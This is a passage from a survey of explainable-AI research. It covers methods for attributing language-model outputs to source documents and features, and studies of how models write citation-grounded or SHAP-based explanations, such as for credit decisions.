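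Qi and colleagues combine two internal signals in a method called MIRAGE. For each word i of the answer, it compares the model's probabilities for the next word with and without the documents:

mᵢ = D( P with documents ‖ P without documents )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the answer "The museum opened in 1998", the year would probably have a high m and "in" a low one. For each word with a high m, MIRAGE finds the word that the model would have written without the documents. It then uses gradients to find which document words most affect the difference in probability between the original word and this alternative, and cites the documents that contain those document words.

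By default, a word counts as dependent on the documents if its m is at least one standard deviation above the average for that answer. Because the threshold is relative to each answer, even an answer that came almost entirely from memory will often have a few words that pass.

Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human judgments on 1,144 test cases in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. With the default threshold, MIRAGE agreed with the human judgments 83.4 percent of the time. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters agreed 68.0 percent of the time on the original texts and 84.2 percent on English translations. This is a good result for MIRAGE, which needs no extra model. However, people judged whether each document supported the answer, so their labels can't confirm that MIRAGE finds the documents that influenced the answer. Finding those documents is its main advantage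 over an entailment test.

### Asking the model to name its evidence

Any model can be asked which evidence it used, even if only its text output is available. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested whether models name the right evidence, which is a separate matter from whether they explain themselves well. They tested ten models that accept both text and images, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They gave each model two inputs and asked for an answer based on both, as well as the answer that each input alone would support. Then they ran the model on each input alone. If only one input reproduced the joint answer, they counted that input as decisive.

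One task has 55 driving questions about six camera views, and the view with the evidence was known. The views were split into two sets, only one of which contained that view. When a model's statements singled out one set, it was the correct one in 97.3 percent of cases. When running the model on each set alone singled out one set, it was correct in 86.9 percent of cases.

Asking the model seems to work better than testing it here, but the score measures whether the evidence was found, and a model can recognize which camera shows the traffic light without having relied on that camera for its answer. Javadov and colleagues say that the result does not establish what individual predictions depended on. The test is also small, with 55 questions.

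The models were much worse at judging whether one input was enough. In another task, they assigned genres to 300 films from a plot summary and a poster. Their statements implied that neither input alone would give the same answer as both together in 14.3 percent of cases, but this was true in 38.0 percent. When a model had only one input, it also predicted its answer with both. The median predicted rate of change was 9.6 percent, and the actual rate was 70.1 percent. A single added genre counted as a change, but the actual rate was still 62.9 percent under a looser rule.

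Asking for these reports also changed some of the answers, so the results describe models that are asked for reports. Even so, a pipeline that uses only the evidence a model names would probably leave out inputs that affected the answer.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers often judge a selection by two numbers. With x as the full input, E as the selected evidence and y as the model's answer,

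sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | E)

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without E)

Sufficiency is how much the probability of the model's answer drops when the model is given only the evidence, so a good selection scores near zero. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the evidence is removed from the input, so a good selection scores high. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 on the full input, 0.85 on the evidence alone and 0.30 on the rest, sufficiency is 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.60.

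The museum example shows why researchers use both measures. If the evidence includes only one of the two sentences that give the year, its sufficiency is perfect but its comprehensiveness is zero, because the other sentence still produces the answer. Including both sentences raises comprehensiveness. But the entire document would score just as well on both measures, so it only makes sense to compare selections of similar length.

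Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, adapted the measures to models that return only text, without probabilities. Their versions count what remains of an answer sentence y, not what is lost:

S = F(new text written from E alone, y)

C = F(new text written from x without E, y)

Gap = S − C

F measures how far the new text preserves y. Here a *low* C is good, the reverse of ordinary comprehensiveness.

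They first train a small model to tell real pairs of prompts and responses from mismatched ones, then use it to train the selector, which picks the prompt sentences behind a given answer sentence. Training takes about 20,000 queries to the explained model, and the trained selector needs no further queries. The version of LIME they compared it with needs 1,000 queries per prompt, so the selector uses fewer queries in total after about 20 prompts.

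They tested it on short biographies that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B wrote from lists of facts. An entailment model scored how far each new text preserved the original sentence:

| Who or what chose the facts | Gap, Llama | Gap, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.283 |
| Matching words and phrases | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| The trained selector | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME, adapted to text-only models | 0.131 | 0.250 |
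| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| The explained model itself | 0.066 | 0.289 |

The selector did far better than chance and nearly as well as LIME, with a small fraction of the compute. Rezaee and colleagues' claim that it beats self-explanation holds for Llama but not for Gemma, whose own selections had the largest gap of all.

The ranking also depends heavily on F. When F measured similarity of meaning between sentences instead of entailment, the selector's gap shrank to 0.023 for both models, while simple matching of words and phrases reached 0.240 and 0.247. The entailment score forces a choice between "implied" and "contradicted", even when a new biography doesn't mention the fact.

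The experiment doesn't show that the selector finds causes in general. The selector learns which prompt sentences tend to go with which answer sentences, so it could pick a fact that fits the answer even if the model used a different one. The experiment also tested an easy case, biographies written from a list of facts. For open-ended conversation, Rezaee and colleagues compared the selector's choices only with those of other language models, which tests whether the choices are plausible, not whether the model used those sentences.

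### Inputs the model has never met

All these tests run the model on altered inputs. If the alteration makes an input unrealistic, the output may change for that reason rather than because information is missing. SHAP, for example, can combine one applicant's age with another's work history and produce a 20-year-old who has held the same job for 25 years. The risk model's training data included no such person, so its estimate for one is weak evidence of how it assesses real applicants.

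Removing parts of a text also makes the input unnatural, to varying degrees. Deleting a whole sentence usually leaves something readable, though a later "he" may no longer refer to anyone. Deleting single words, or replacing them with random words or zeros, produces text unlike anything in the training data. If the answer's probability then falls, it is hard to tell how much of the fall is due to the damaged text rather than the lost information.

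Madsen and colleagues propose that an attribution should count as faithful only under two conditions. The first, *agreement*, is that its scores predict the effect of an alteration to within a set tolerance ξ:

|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

The second condition, *validity*, is that tests alter the input only in ways that occurred in the model's training. Most existing models would fail this condition when words are replaced in the usual ways, so Madsen and colleagues trained a new language model, Steerling-8B, to restore words hidden by a mask symbol. Text with masked words is therefore a normal input for it. A word's score is the change in the output when the mask replaces it.

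Training a model this way answers the objection about strange inputs, but it doesn't help a bank explain its existing risk model unless the bank retrains it. Madsen and colleagues think that adding the training later, by fine-tuning, would give weaker guarantees. The loss in ability seems moderate. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 percent of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

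A familiar mask does not solve the problem of redundant evidence, however. Hiding either of the two museum sentences alone still leaves the answer unchanged, so both score zero. A model trained to restore hidden words may also guess them from the surrounding words, in which case the mask removes less information than it appears to.

### Evidence that works through intermediate steps

Many models now write out several steps before answering, and a sentence in the prompt may affect the answer only through an early step. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that the usual methods miss this because they score only the prompt's direct influence on the answer. Their method, CAGE, uses any existing attribution method to measure how much each sentence the model wrote depends on every sentence before it, whether in the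 prompt or in the model's own text. CAGE then sets negative influences to zero, scales the rest so that the influences on each sentence sum to 1, and multiplies the influences along every path from the prompt to the answer.

For example, suppose the answer depends 20 percent on prompt sentence A and 80 percent on an intermediate step, and that step depends 25 percent on A and 75 percent on prompt sentence B:

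A: 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40

B: 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

Looking only at direct influence would give A all the credit and leave out B, although B matters more.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, so that they knew which sentences the solution needed. They counted a needed sentence as covered if its share of the credit was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 percent on average. For example, with simple removal as the underlying method, coverage for Llama 3 8B rose from 0.262 to 0.437. The best average coverage in the experiment was 0.635, so more than a third of the needed sentences still got too little or too much credit.

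Walker and Ewetz also replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence markers, in order of the sentences' scores, and measured how quickly the original output became improbable. CAGE did better than direct attribution in all 80 comparisons on three datasets, but the markers are the kind of unfamiliar input that Madsen and colleagues object to. Walker and Ewetz did not compare CAGE with *ContextCite* or similar methods, so the results don't show that it is the best available method. CAGE also discards negative influence, so the evidence leaves out sentences that counted against the answer. If the answer was to refuse a loan, for example, the evidence would omit the credit history that helped the applicant.

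### SHAP and causes inside a model

A loan explanation relies on both the signs and the sizes of SHAP values. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested both against direct interventions, but on features inside a language model rather than features of a loan application.

One study used a sparse autoencoder to break down the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, into 32,768 features. The researchers then trained two classifiers to judge from these features whether a movie review was positive, and used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the classifiers' judgments. To measure the features' real effects on GPT-2, they strengthened 116 of them one at a time and recorded how the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

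| SHAP values from | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Small neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |

The correlations with size are weak but statistically significant, while those with direction are not distinguishable from zero. These SHAP values are averages over many reviews. Scores for individual reviews did better on direction, but their correlations were still only 0.144 and 0.094 in a test on features active in the review.

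Other attribution methods did no better on the neural network, even though they agreed fairly well with SHAP and with one another (correlations between 0.42 and 0.80). So agreement between methods is weak evidence that any of them is right.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP usually ranked the changed features above others, scoring 0.792 where chance gives 0.5. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, the score was 0.520. The methods were much better at detecting added sentiment than removed sentiment. This could matter for loan applicants who are refused because of something missing from their file, although nobody has shown the same difference for loan models.

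The study covers one small model, one layer and one task. SHAP scored the classifiers, while the interventions changed GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to find out whether they could learn anything about the language model from the scores. But the correlation may be weak partly because the classifiers and GPT-2 use the features differently, even if SHAP describes the classifiers well. This problem does not arise when a bank computes SHAP values for the same model that makes its decisions.

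## How does a language model write an explanation from selected passages?

Once a system has selected its passages, the writer model turns them into connected sentences. Most current systems do this by prompting a general-purpose language model, and they differ mainly in how closely they tie each sentence to particular passages. Earlier systems used a network trained specifically for this task on explanations that people had written.

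### An early trained system

Majumder, Camburu and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations*, describe one such system, RExC, which they first released in 2021. It both makes a decision and explains it, in five steps:

1. Pick out the most important words of the input.
2. Give them to a model of everyday knowledge, which generates short statements about them.
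3. Keep the most relevant statements.
4. Write an explanation from those statements.
5. Predict the answer from the explanation and the input.

One of RExC's tasks is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, the first sentence mentions men in a bicycle race and the second mentions people riding bikes. RExC picks out those phrases, adds that a bicycle race requires bikes and that men are people, and concludes that the second sentence follows from the first.

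On this task, human raters said that 93.9 percent of RExC's explanations justified the answer, compared with 82.7 percent for the best earlier system and 83.2 percent for RExC without the step that picks out words. Selecting evidence clearly improved the ratings, but the raters saw only correct answers and judged how convincing the explanations were. The explanation can influence the answer because it comes first, but the last step also receives the original input, so RExC could still answer without relying on its explanation.

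### Selecting, grouping and writing

Slobodkin and colleagues get a similar sequence mainly from prompts and a few examples. Their method, Attribute First, then Generate, produces answers to questions or summaries of several documents:

1. The model copies out exact stretches of text, or spans, h₁, …, hₘ. For a question, it looks for spans that help answer it, and for a summary, it looks for the main content. Software searches the documents for each span and drops any it cannot find.
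2. The model sorts the spans into ordered clusters C₁, …, Cₙ, with one cluster for each sentence it will write.
3. The model writes the sentences one at a time. Sentence i + 1 should maximize

p(sᵢ₊₁ | s₁, …, sᵢ, Cᵢ₊₁)

The model generates the next sentence conditioned on the sentences so far and the next cluster of spans. The prompt includes an instruction to cover "all and only" the spans in that cluster. The finished sentence cites those spans, so nobody has to look for a source afterward.

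Suppose someone asks what happened to a town's museum, and the model selects three spans:

- h₁: "opened in a former mill in 1998"
- h₂: "the collector Anna Weiss paid for the building"
- h₃: "a flood forced it to close in 2011"

The model puts h₁ and h₂ in the first cluster and h₃ in the second. From the first cluster it writes, "The museum opened in 1998 in a former mill, which the collector Anna Weiss paid for." It then receives that sentence together with the second cluster and writes, "It closed in 2011 after a flood." A reader who doubts the flood needs to check only h₃.

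The model needs the earlier sentences to write a coherent paragraph. When Slobodkin and colleagues removed them from the prompt, one answer gave the length of the Ohio River in two consecutive sentences. Of 113 sentences they examined, about 30 percent fitted the text better when the model could see the earlier sentences. But the model can also carry facts from the earlier sentences into the new one. If the second museum sentence began "The mill closed", the word "mill" would come from h₁, which that sentence does not cite.

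In a variant of the method, the model groups the spans and drafts the sentences in one response, then combines the drafts into a final text. Each final sentence cites the spans that the plan listed for it. The variant gives the model more freedom to revise but loosens the link between a sentence and its spans.

### The text around the spans

The formula leaves out the document text around the marked spans, which the writer also sees, up to the last marked span in each document. If D stands for this surrounding text, a fuller formula would be

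p(sᵢ₊₁ | s₁, …, sᵢ, Cᵢ₊₁, D)

The surrounding text is useful because h₃ alone doesn't show what "it" refers to. But when that text is included, the markers direct the writer to the spans without preventing it from using other sentences. If a nearby sentence mentions that the museum owned 400 paintings, the writer can include that number in a sentence that cites only h₃.

Additions like this occurred in the experiments. Human judges found 109 sentences that their citations did not fully support. About 42 percent of these had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as a marked span or in an adjacent one. In one summary, the writer named Obama where the cited text had only "the president", so the sentence was true to the document but went beyond the selected evidence.

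### Results on questions and summaries

Slobodkin and colleagues tested the method on 45 questions and 65 sets of news articles, using Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023. They compared it with joint citation, in which the model adds document numbers as it writes, and with a method that searches for sources after the text is finished. They used an entailment test to estimate how many sentences followed from their citations. The table also gives the average length of the text cited for each sentence, in tokens (words or pieces of words).

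| Method | Questions: supported | Questions: tokens cited | Summaries: supported | Summaries: tokens cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint citation | 49.8% | 2,153 | 88.7% | 844 |
| Citation afterward | 50.2% | 149 | 67.8% | 138 |
| Select, group, write | 78.7% | 65 | 79.5% | 93 |
| Select, then group and write together | 89.3% | 48 | 72.8% | 75 |

On questions, selecting the evidence first did much better than joint citation. On summaries, it did worse by 9 to 16 percentage points.

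The scores are hard to compare because joint citation points to whole documents, while the other method points to short spans. A sentence is more likely to be supported somewhere in 844 tokens than in 75, so the lower score on summaries partly reflects a stricter standard. A system could raise its score further by citing every document for every sentence, but this would help the reader very little. A reader who finds the spans insufficient can still open the full document.

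Length can also lower the measured score of joint citation, because an entailment model may fail to detect support in a very long text. Joint citation left 26.9 percent of its sentences uncited on the questions, compared with 3.4 percent on the summaries. The gap of 29 to 40 points on questions probably exaggerates the advantage of selecting first.

Adding citations afterward is a fairer comparison, since that method also cites short passages. Its passages were longer than the selected spans but supported fewer sentences on both tasks. This is better evidence that choosing the spans first helps, although the comparison covers only one way of adding citations later.

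Summaries may have lower support scores because they combine details from several articles, whereas an answer of two or three sentences can often stay close to a few spans. Expanding each span to the full sentence around it raised the scores by only 1.1 to 2.2 points, so incomplete sentences explain little of the shortfall on summaries.

Fragments were a bigger problem for a much smaller model that Slobodkin and colleagues trained for the same steps. When one version of it selected and grouped the spans in a single step, support on summaries was 48.9 percent with the spans alone and 83.9 percent with full sentences. Many of its spans probably left out necessary words.

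### The human evaluation

Human judges compared joint citation with the variant that groups and writes together. They counted partial support as no support.

| Method | Questions: supported | Questions: checking time | Summaries: supported | Summaries: checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint citation | 87.6% | 59 seconds | 89.3% | 47 seconds |
| Selection first | 94.4% | 35 seconds | 79.9% | 22 seconds |

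The judges' results favor the same side as the automatic test on both tasks, but on questions the difference is only 7 points, compared with about 40 in the automatic test. The 7-point difference is uncertain because there were only 45 questions and the judges agreed only moderately with one another (0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The reduction in checking time is clearer, at 41 percent for questions and 53 percent for summaries. Faster checking makes a reader more likely to check, but someone who reads only the marked spans can miss a qualification beside them. If the document went on to say that the museum reopened in 2013, h₃ would still fully support "It closed in 2011", but the reader would wrongly think the museum had stayed closed.

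The answers were about as fluent as those with joint citation but slightly less helpful (4.5 compared with 4.7 on a five-point scale). Because of the extra steps, an answer took about 10 seconds instead of 7, and a summary took about 50 seconds instead of 9.

All these scores concern faithfulness to the evidence. None of them measures whether a span caused the sentence that cites it.

### Checking one fact at a time

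A sentence often contains several facts, and a reader may doubt only one of them. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) proposes *localized attribution queries*, in which the reader highlights part of the output and asks for its source. The system first rewrites the highlighted words as a statement that makes sense on its own. For example, "They deserve to know what they are eating" becomes a statement about consumers. The system then looks for the source spans that support that statement. Prompting a language model to find them worked much better than comparing the model's internal representations of the output and the source.

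This rewriting exposed a weakness in the selected spans. Hirsch and colleagues split the output of Attribute First, then Generate into single facts and tested each one against its citation. They did this with the facts as worded and again after rewriting them to stand alone:

| | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fact as worded, automatic test | 88.0% | 80.3% |
| Fact rewritten to stand alone, automatic test | 83.9% | 58.0% |
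| Fact rewritten to stand alone, human check | 53.6% | 54.3% |

In the museum example, an explanation can state a correct fact but cite incomplete evidence for it. The span "a flood forced it to close in 2011" supports "It closed in 2011" but not "The museum closed in 2011", because the museum's name is elsewhere in the document.

The automatic test and the human check differ by 30 points on questions. The true figure is uncertain because the human check covered only 20 examples per task and the researchers were the judges. When they checked the rewritten facts against the full source documents, support was about 91 percent on both tasks, so most of the missing support was in the documents but outside the selected spans.

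Citing sources for each fact separately can also reduce how much source text a reader has to read. In a set of summaries where people had marked the sources, the source text for a single fact averaged 128 characters, 45 percent less than the 231 for a full summary sentence. Hirsch and colleagues report a saving of 54 percent, but they appear to have compared the 128 with the wrong figure in their table, the length of the full source sentences behind a single fact.

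When a language model narrowed the cited spans to fit each rewritten fact, automatically measured support fell from 83.9 to 69.6 percent on questions and from 58.0 to 42.4 percent on summaries.

### Finding evidence for implicit questions

The selected passages can also lack background that the reader needs but didn't ask about. Someone who asks "What is dependency injection?", a way of organizing software, may first need to know what a dependency is. An ordinary document system searches using only the original question, so the model has to supply the rest from its training.

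Sovrano and Bacchelli (2026), in *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, extend the search to this background. They draw on the philosopher Peter Achinstein's theory that to explain something is to answer the implicit questions around it as well as the question asked. Their method, *chain-of-illocution prompting*, works as follows:

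1. A language model reads a textbook in advance and writes questions that each paragraph answers. For a Java textbook, it produced 40,737.
2. When a user asks something, the system finds 25 similar questions in this collection and adds some simple ones of the form "What is X?"
3. It searches the textbook for passages that answer each question and drops questions for which it finds none.
4. It keeps the five questions with the best-matching passages.
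5. The writer receives the original question and these five, each with its passages, and writes the explanation.

For dependency injection, the five questions included "What is the Dependency Inversion Principle?" and "What is dependency in the context of classes?" These questions change the selection step more than the writing step. The model still writes freely from everything it receives, without a plan that assigns a passage to each sentence.

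Sovrano and Bacchelli tested six models on 90 popular programming questions from the website Stack Overflow, using three textbooks. They split each explanation into clauses and counted a clause as adhering to the textbook if its similarity to some clause in the book was at least 0.7. With no textbook, the median share of adhering clauses was zero. These are the medians for the four models with clear gains:

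| Model | Ordinary search | With implicit questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33.3% | 54.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 40.0% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 33.3% | 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 35.4% |

The gains for GPT-4o and Mixtral were weak or not statistically significant. Averaged over all six models, adherence rose by 34 percent of its starting level, or one to two more adhering clauses per explanation. Even in the best case, almost half the clauses did not match the textbook. All six models are now old, and newer ones may follow the passages more closely or less closely.

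Similarity is a rough measure of support, because a correct paraphrase can score below 0.7 and a clause that reverses the book's meaning can score above it. The method also gives the writing model more textbook text than an ordinary search, so part of the gain may come from the extra text rather than from the choice of questions.

Explanations that followed the selected passages more closely were not always more accurate. One question concerned the difference between "self" and "yourself" in the programming language Smalltalk. The search missed the textbook's brief mention of "yourself", and the smaller models wrote, incorrectly, that "yourself" did not exist. The larger models usually avoided this mistake because they drew on information from their training. But drawing on training also led GPT-4o to recommend a file-reading tool that the textbook never mentions, even though the prompt included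 an instruction to give a page reference with every statement.

Sovrano and Bacchelli also asked 165 people to rate explanations from two of the models, with the page references removed. The added questions did not significantly lower ratings of satisfaction, relevance or perceived correctness. But explanations written without a textbook scored almost as well, so the ratings measure only plausibility.

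### A quotation after every claim

Yeginbergen and colleagues tested *structured inline citation*, a format in which the model puts a document number and an exact quotation after every claim. The model picks each quotation after writing the claim, which reverses the order in Attribute First, then Generate and makes post-rationalization possible.

The models were better at naming the right document than at quoting the right part of it. With prompting alone, Qwen3-8B scored 58.1 out of 100 for documents on biomedical questions but only 6.2 for quotations. The gap was smaller for Gemma 3. Document scores were also higher than quotation scores on the other two datasets and in the versions that enforce or repair quotations. This suggests that a citation to a whole document can hide much uncertainty about where the evidence is.

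A document's position also mattered. Each biomedical question came with five documents, and 81.8 percent of the citations went to the first two, compared with the 40 percent expected from an even spread. The order of search results may therefore influence which evidence the explanation cites.

Answers to yes-or-no questions had the fewest citations. The models often gave a direct answer and a sentence or two of explanation before citing anything. On the biomedical yes-or-no questions, the version that relied on prompting alone scored 81.8 for correct answers, while the versions that repaired or enforced quotations scored 69.5 and 63.9. Yeginbergen and colleagues attribute the higher score to missing citations. But the stricter format may have made some answers worse, since leaving out a citation does not in itself make an answer correct.

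One possible reason is that the stricter versions stop after three failed retries and return a message that they cannot answer from the documents. This happened on about 40 percent of a set of general-knowledge questions. Some documents may not have contained a sentence that directly stated the answer. For example, one question was about who won the American Civil War battle of Philippi, and its document was a biography of a Union general. In such a case, declining to answer is better than attaching a quotation that doesn't support the claim.

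## How does a language model turn feature scores into an explanation?

A writer model can quote a passage directly, but it has to explain what a score means. A value of −0.05 for credit history, for example, only helps a loan applicant who knows what it means for the decision.

### Why scores need words

SHAP scores usually appear in a chart with a bar or arrow for each feature. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) tested how well people without data science training understand such charts. They asked 68 people to imagine working at a bank and to answer questions about a credit model's decisions. Each person answered every question twice, once from a SHAP plot and once from a story that GPT-4 wrote from SHAP scores.

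| Question | Story | Plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best gives the reason for the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would a change in two features probably affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the story or plot? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you give this person credit? (agreement with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. The story and the plot for each question were about different applicants, so one may have been an easier case, but that probably can't explain a gap of 50 points. The stories did not make people more likely to reach the same decision as the model.

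In a separate survey, people without data science training found the stories convincing in 93.2 percent of cases, compared with 77.8 percent for data scientists. Five of the data scientists objected that the stories made assumptions beyond the facts. In one of the published stories, GPT-4 also wrote that the applicant lived in their own house, although the applicant's data lists rented housing.

### Which scores to mention and how to phrase them

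Every system that puts scores into words has to choose which scores to mention and how to phrase them. Feldhus and colleagues measure the first choice by *coverage*, the share of the total score that belongs to the words an explanation mentions:

coverage = (sum of |score| over the words mentioned) / (sum of |score| over all words)

Suppose a movie review contains the words "definitely" (0.75), "a" (0.14), "girl" (−0.31) and "movie" (0.15). The absolute scores sum to 1.35, so an explanation that mentions only "definitely" has a coverage of 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.56. Adding "girl" raises the coverage to 0.79. An explanation with full coverage would have to discuss every word, so full coverage is not the goal. Feldhus and colleagues counted only positive scores in their experiment, which were those that favored the predicted label.

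An explanation can include the numbers or leave them out. *LLMs for XAI* (2024) tried one prompt that required the model to state every feature value and contribution, and another that told it to state none of them. Readers in the study by Feldhus and colleagues rated the usefulness of numeric scores at about 2.5 out of 5, and rated associations and background at 4 or above.

### Heatmaps, templates and GPT-3.5

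Feldhus and colleagues first released their study in 2022 and added GPT-3.5 in 2023. They explained two versions of BERT, an early language model. One judged whether movie reviews were positive or negative, and the other sorted news articles into four topics. Integrated gradients supplied a score for each word, and the researchers compared four ways of presenting the evidence:

- A heatmap colored each word by its score.
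- A separately trained model extracted important words (for the reviews only).
- A program filled in sentence templates.
- GPT-3.5 wrote an explanation.

The template program looked for groups of adjacent or nearby words with high average scores and added the five highest-scoring single words. It merged neighboring words, kept the candidates with the best coverage, and inserted them into ready-made sentences about which words mattered most. GPT-3.5 received the predicted label, the whole text with a score in brackets after each word, and a request for a brief explanation.

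Ten people with degrees in computational linguistics, but little or no experience with explanation methods, saw 80 reviews and 120 news articles, each with one form of explanation at a time. They guessed which label BERT had predicted and rated each explanation from 1 to 7.

| | Correct guesses | Helpfulness | Ease of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviews** | | | |
| Heatmap | 90.8% | 4.73 | 4.35 |
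| Extracted words | 85.9% | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| Template | 87.5% | 4.46 | 4.67 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.1% | 5.80 | 5.88 |
| **News** | | | |
| Heatmap | 79.8% | 5.26 | 5.02 |
| Template | 79.5% | 4.65 | 4.90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.6% | 5.63 | 5.77 |

People rated the GPT-3.5 text highest on both tasks, but it helped them guess the label only on the reviews. On news, their guesses were least accurate with it. The templates were less helpful than the heatmaps on both tasks. They were easier to understand than the heatmaps only on the reviews, though Feldhus and colleagues describe them as generally easier.

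The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because participants also saw the original text and could often guess BERT's prediction from it. Cases where BERT was wrong are more informative because common sense then leads to the wrong guess. On those reviews, people guessed correctly 84.7 percent of the time with the GPT-3.5 text, 74.5 percent with heatmaps and 63.9 percent with templates. On news, GPT-3.5 again came last. It may have done well on reviews partly because its text revealed the predicted label. The researchers removed the label and close synonyms, but a remark that the reviewer enjoyed the film would still reveal it.

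The GPT-3.5 text was also less accurate about the scores. For reviews, it interpreted negative scores correctly only 72.5 percent of the time, because it tended to confuse a negative score with negative sentiment. A positive word can have a negative score because it counts against the label "negative". In one case, GPT-3.5 changed "good premise" to "bad premise", and in another it called two of the lowest-scoring words important. It also tended to skip high-scoring words that made little sense as reasons, such as function words, though these may be the most useful evidence of what BERT relied on.

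Templates avoid these mistakes because a program copies the words and their order from the scores. Feldhus and colleagues tested how much this matters by training another language model, T5, to predict BERT's label from the explanation alone. T5 was right 94.3 percent of the time on reviews and 91.9 percent on news when it read templates, compared with 81.3 and 69.2 percent when it read GPT-3.5's explanations. Adding the original text to GPT-3.5's explanations barely helped, although T5 scored above 92 percent on both tasks from the original text alone. T5 should have been able to ignore a bad explanation, so some of this drop may be due to how it was trained.

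In Hong and Roth's more recent experiment, template quotations also helped a language model predict answers much more than reworded evidence did. People prefer fluent text, but rewording seems to lose information that a model can use.

### The same scores in five versions

A faithful template can still mislead its reader. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) includes several explanations of one credit decision, in which a model rated a 22-year-old applicant a good risk. Positive feature scores count toward *bad* risk and negative scores toward good risk. The amount requested had a score of +0.13 and age had a score of −0.12. Renting, the loan's length and the applicant's sex had small negative scores. The applicant's youth was therefore the main reason for the good rating.

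| Method | Account of the applicant's age |
|---|---|
| Fixed template | "negative influence on the prediction" |
| GPT-4.1 copying the style of human examples | Decreased "the predicted value" |
| GPT-4.1 without examples | Contributed to a higher risk |
| GPT-4.1 without examples, with added storytelling rules | Slightly reduced the risk |
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt designed for stories | Might raise concerns, but did not outweigh the positive signals |

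The first two accounts match the sign of the score. But the template begins with the model's prediction of good credit risk, so most readers would take "negative influence" to mean that being young hurt the applicant. The third account reverses the effect, and the last treats the applicant's main advantage as a possible weakness. Only the fourth is both correct and clear about age, but it wrongly presents renting and the loan's length as risks. Pratama and Tseng describe a similar case, in which a fluent credit explanation reversed the direction of three of the four scores that could be checked and left out the largest score.

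Cedro and Martens propose seven measures of how much a text reads like a story, based on features such as connecting words, varied vocabulary and whether shuffling the sentences makes the text less predictable. The prompt designed for stories did best on average, both with and without their added rules. None of the measures compares the text with the feature scores, so an explanation can rank highly even if it reverses the effect of the applicant's age.

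### What the prompt contains

Current systems try to prevent such misreadings by giving the language model more context. The sign of a SHAP score reverses depending on which of the two outcomes it refers to, so Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, fix one outcome and tell the language model to describe every effect relative to it.

The pipeline that Van den Bulck and colleagues used for the 48-month loan starts with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. It estimates the risk, SHAP scores each feature's contribution, and a program ranks the features by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. The program then fills in a prompt. For the applicant in this example, it would contain roughly the following:

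| Part of the prompt | Contents for the loan applicant |
|---|---|
| Goal | Explain why the applicant was refused a loan |
| Dataset | Loan applications from 1970s Germany; the model predicts bad credit risk and did not use sex, age or foreign-worker status |
| Meaning of the scores | A larger score means a stronger influence; positive pushes toward bad risk, negative toward good |
| The applicant's values | 48 months, low balance, "critical" credit history, 5,096 Deutschmarks and so on, each with a description |
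| Comparison | The average or distribution among accepted applicants, such as about 18 months for the loan's length |
| Prediction | 70 percent risk; refusal at 25 percent or more |
| Ranked scores | Loan length +0.14, account balance +0.09, credit history −0.05 |
| Task | Explain the risk estimate, the ranking and direction of the three features, and what to do next |
| Style | At most 250 words, addressed to the applicant, with no SHAP numbers, lists or technical details |

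Much of this information prevents specific misunderstandings. The writer learns from the description of the credit history that "critical" can also mean the applicant has other credits. The percentage of accepted applicants with a "critical" history makes its negative score easier to believe.

The comparison with accepted applicants can also mislead readers about what the score means, because the SHAP values may use a different group as their reference sample. The language model may then explain a score of +0.14 by the gap between 48 and 18 months, although the calculation did not use that gap.

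Choosing a fixed number of features is simple but doesn't guarantee good coverage. The three scores above have a total size of 0.28. If the model's other 14 features each had a score of 0.02, they would also total 0.28, and a text about the top three would cover only half of the attribution. Because the prompt forbids SHAP numbers, the applicant couldn't know this, or whether a feature described as the strongest was far ahead or nearly tied.

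Earlier prompts were similar. Martens and colleagues gave GPT-4 the whole SHAP table and told it to discuss only the most important features in at most eight sentences. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried a full table and one with only the top four features, and chose the shorter table to save space. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) keeps much the same prompt but has the writing model revise its text after feedback from other models.

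### Why a story needs more than scores

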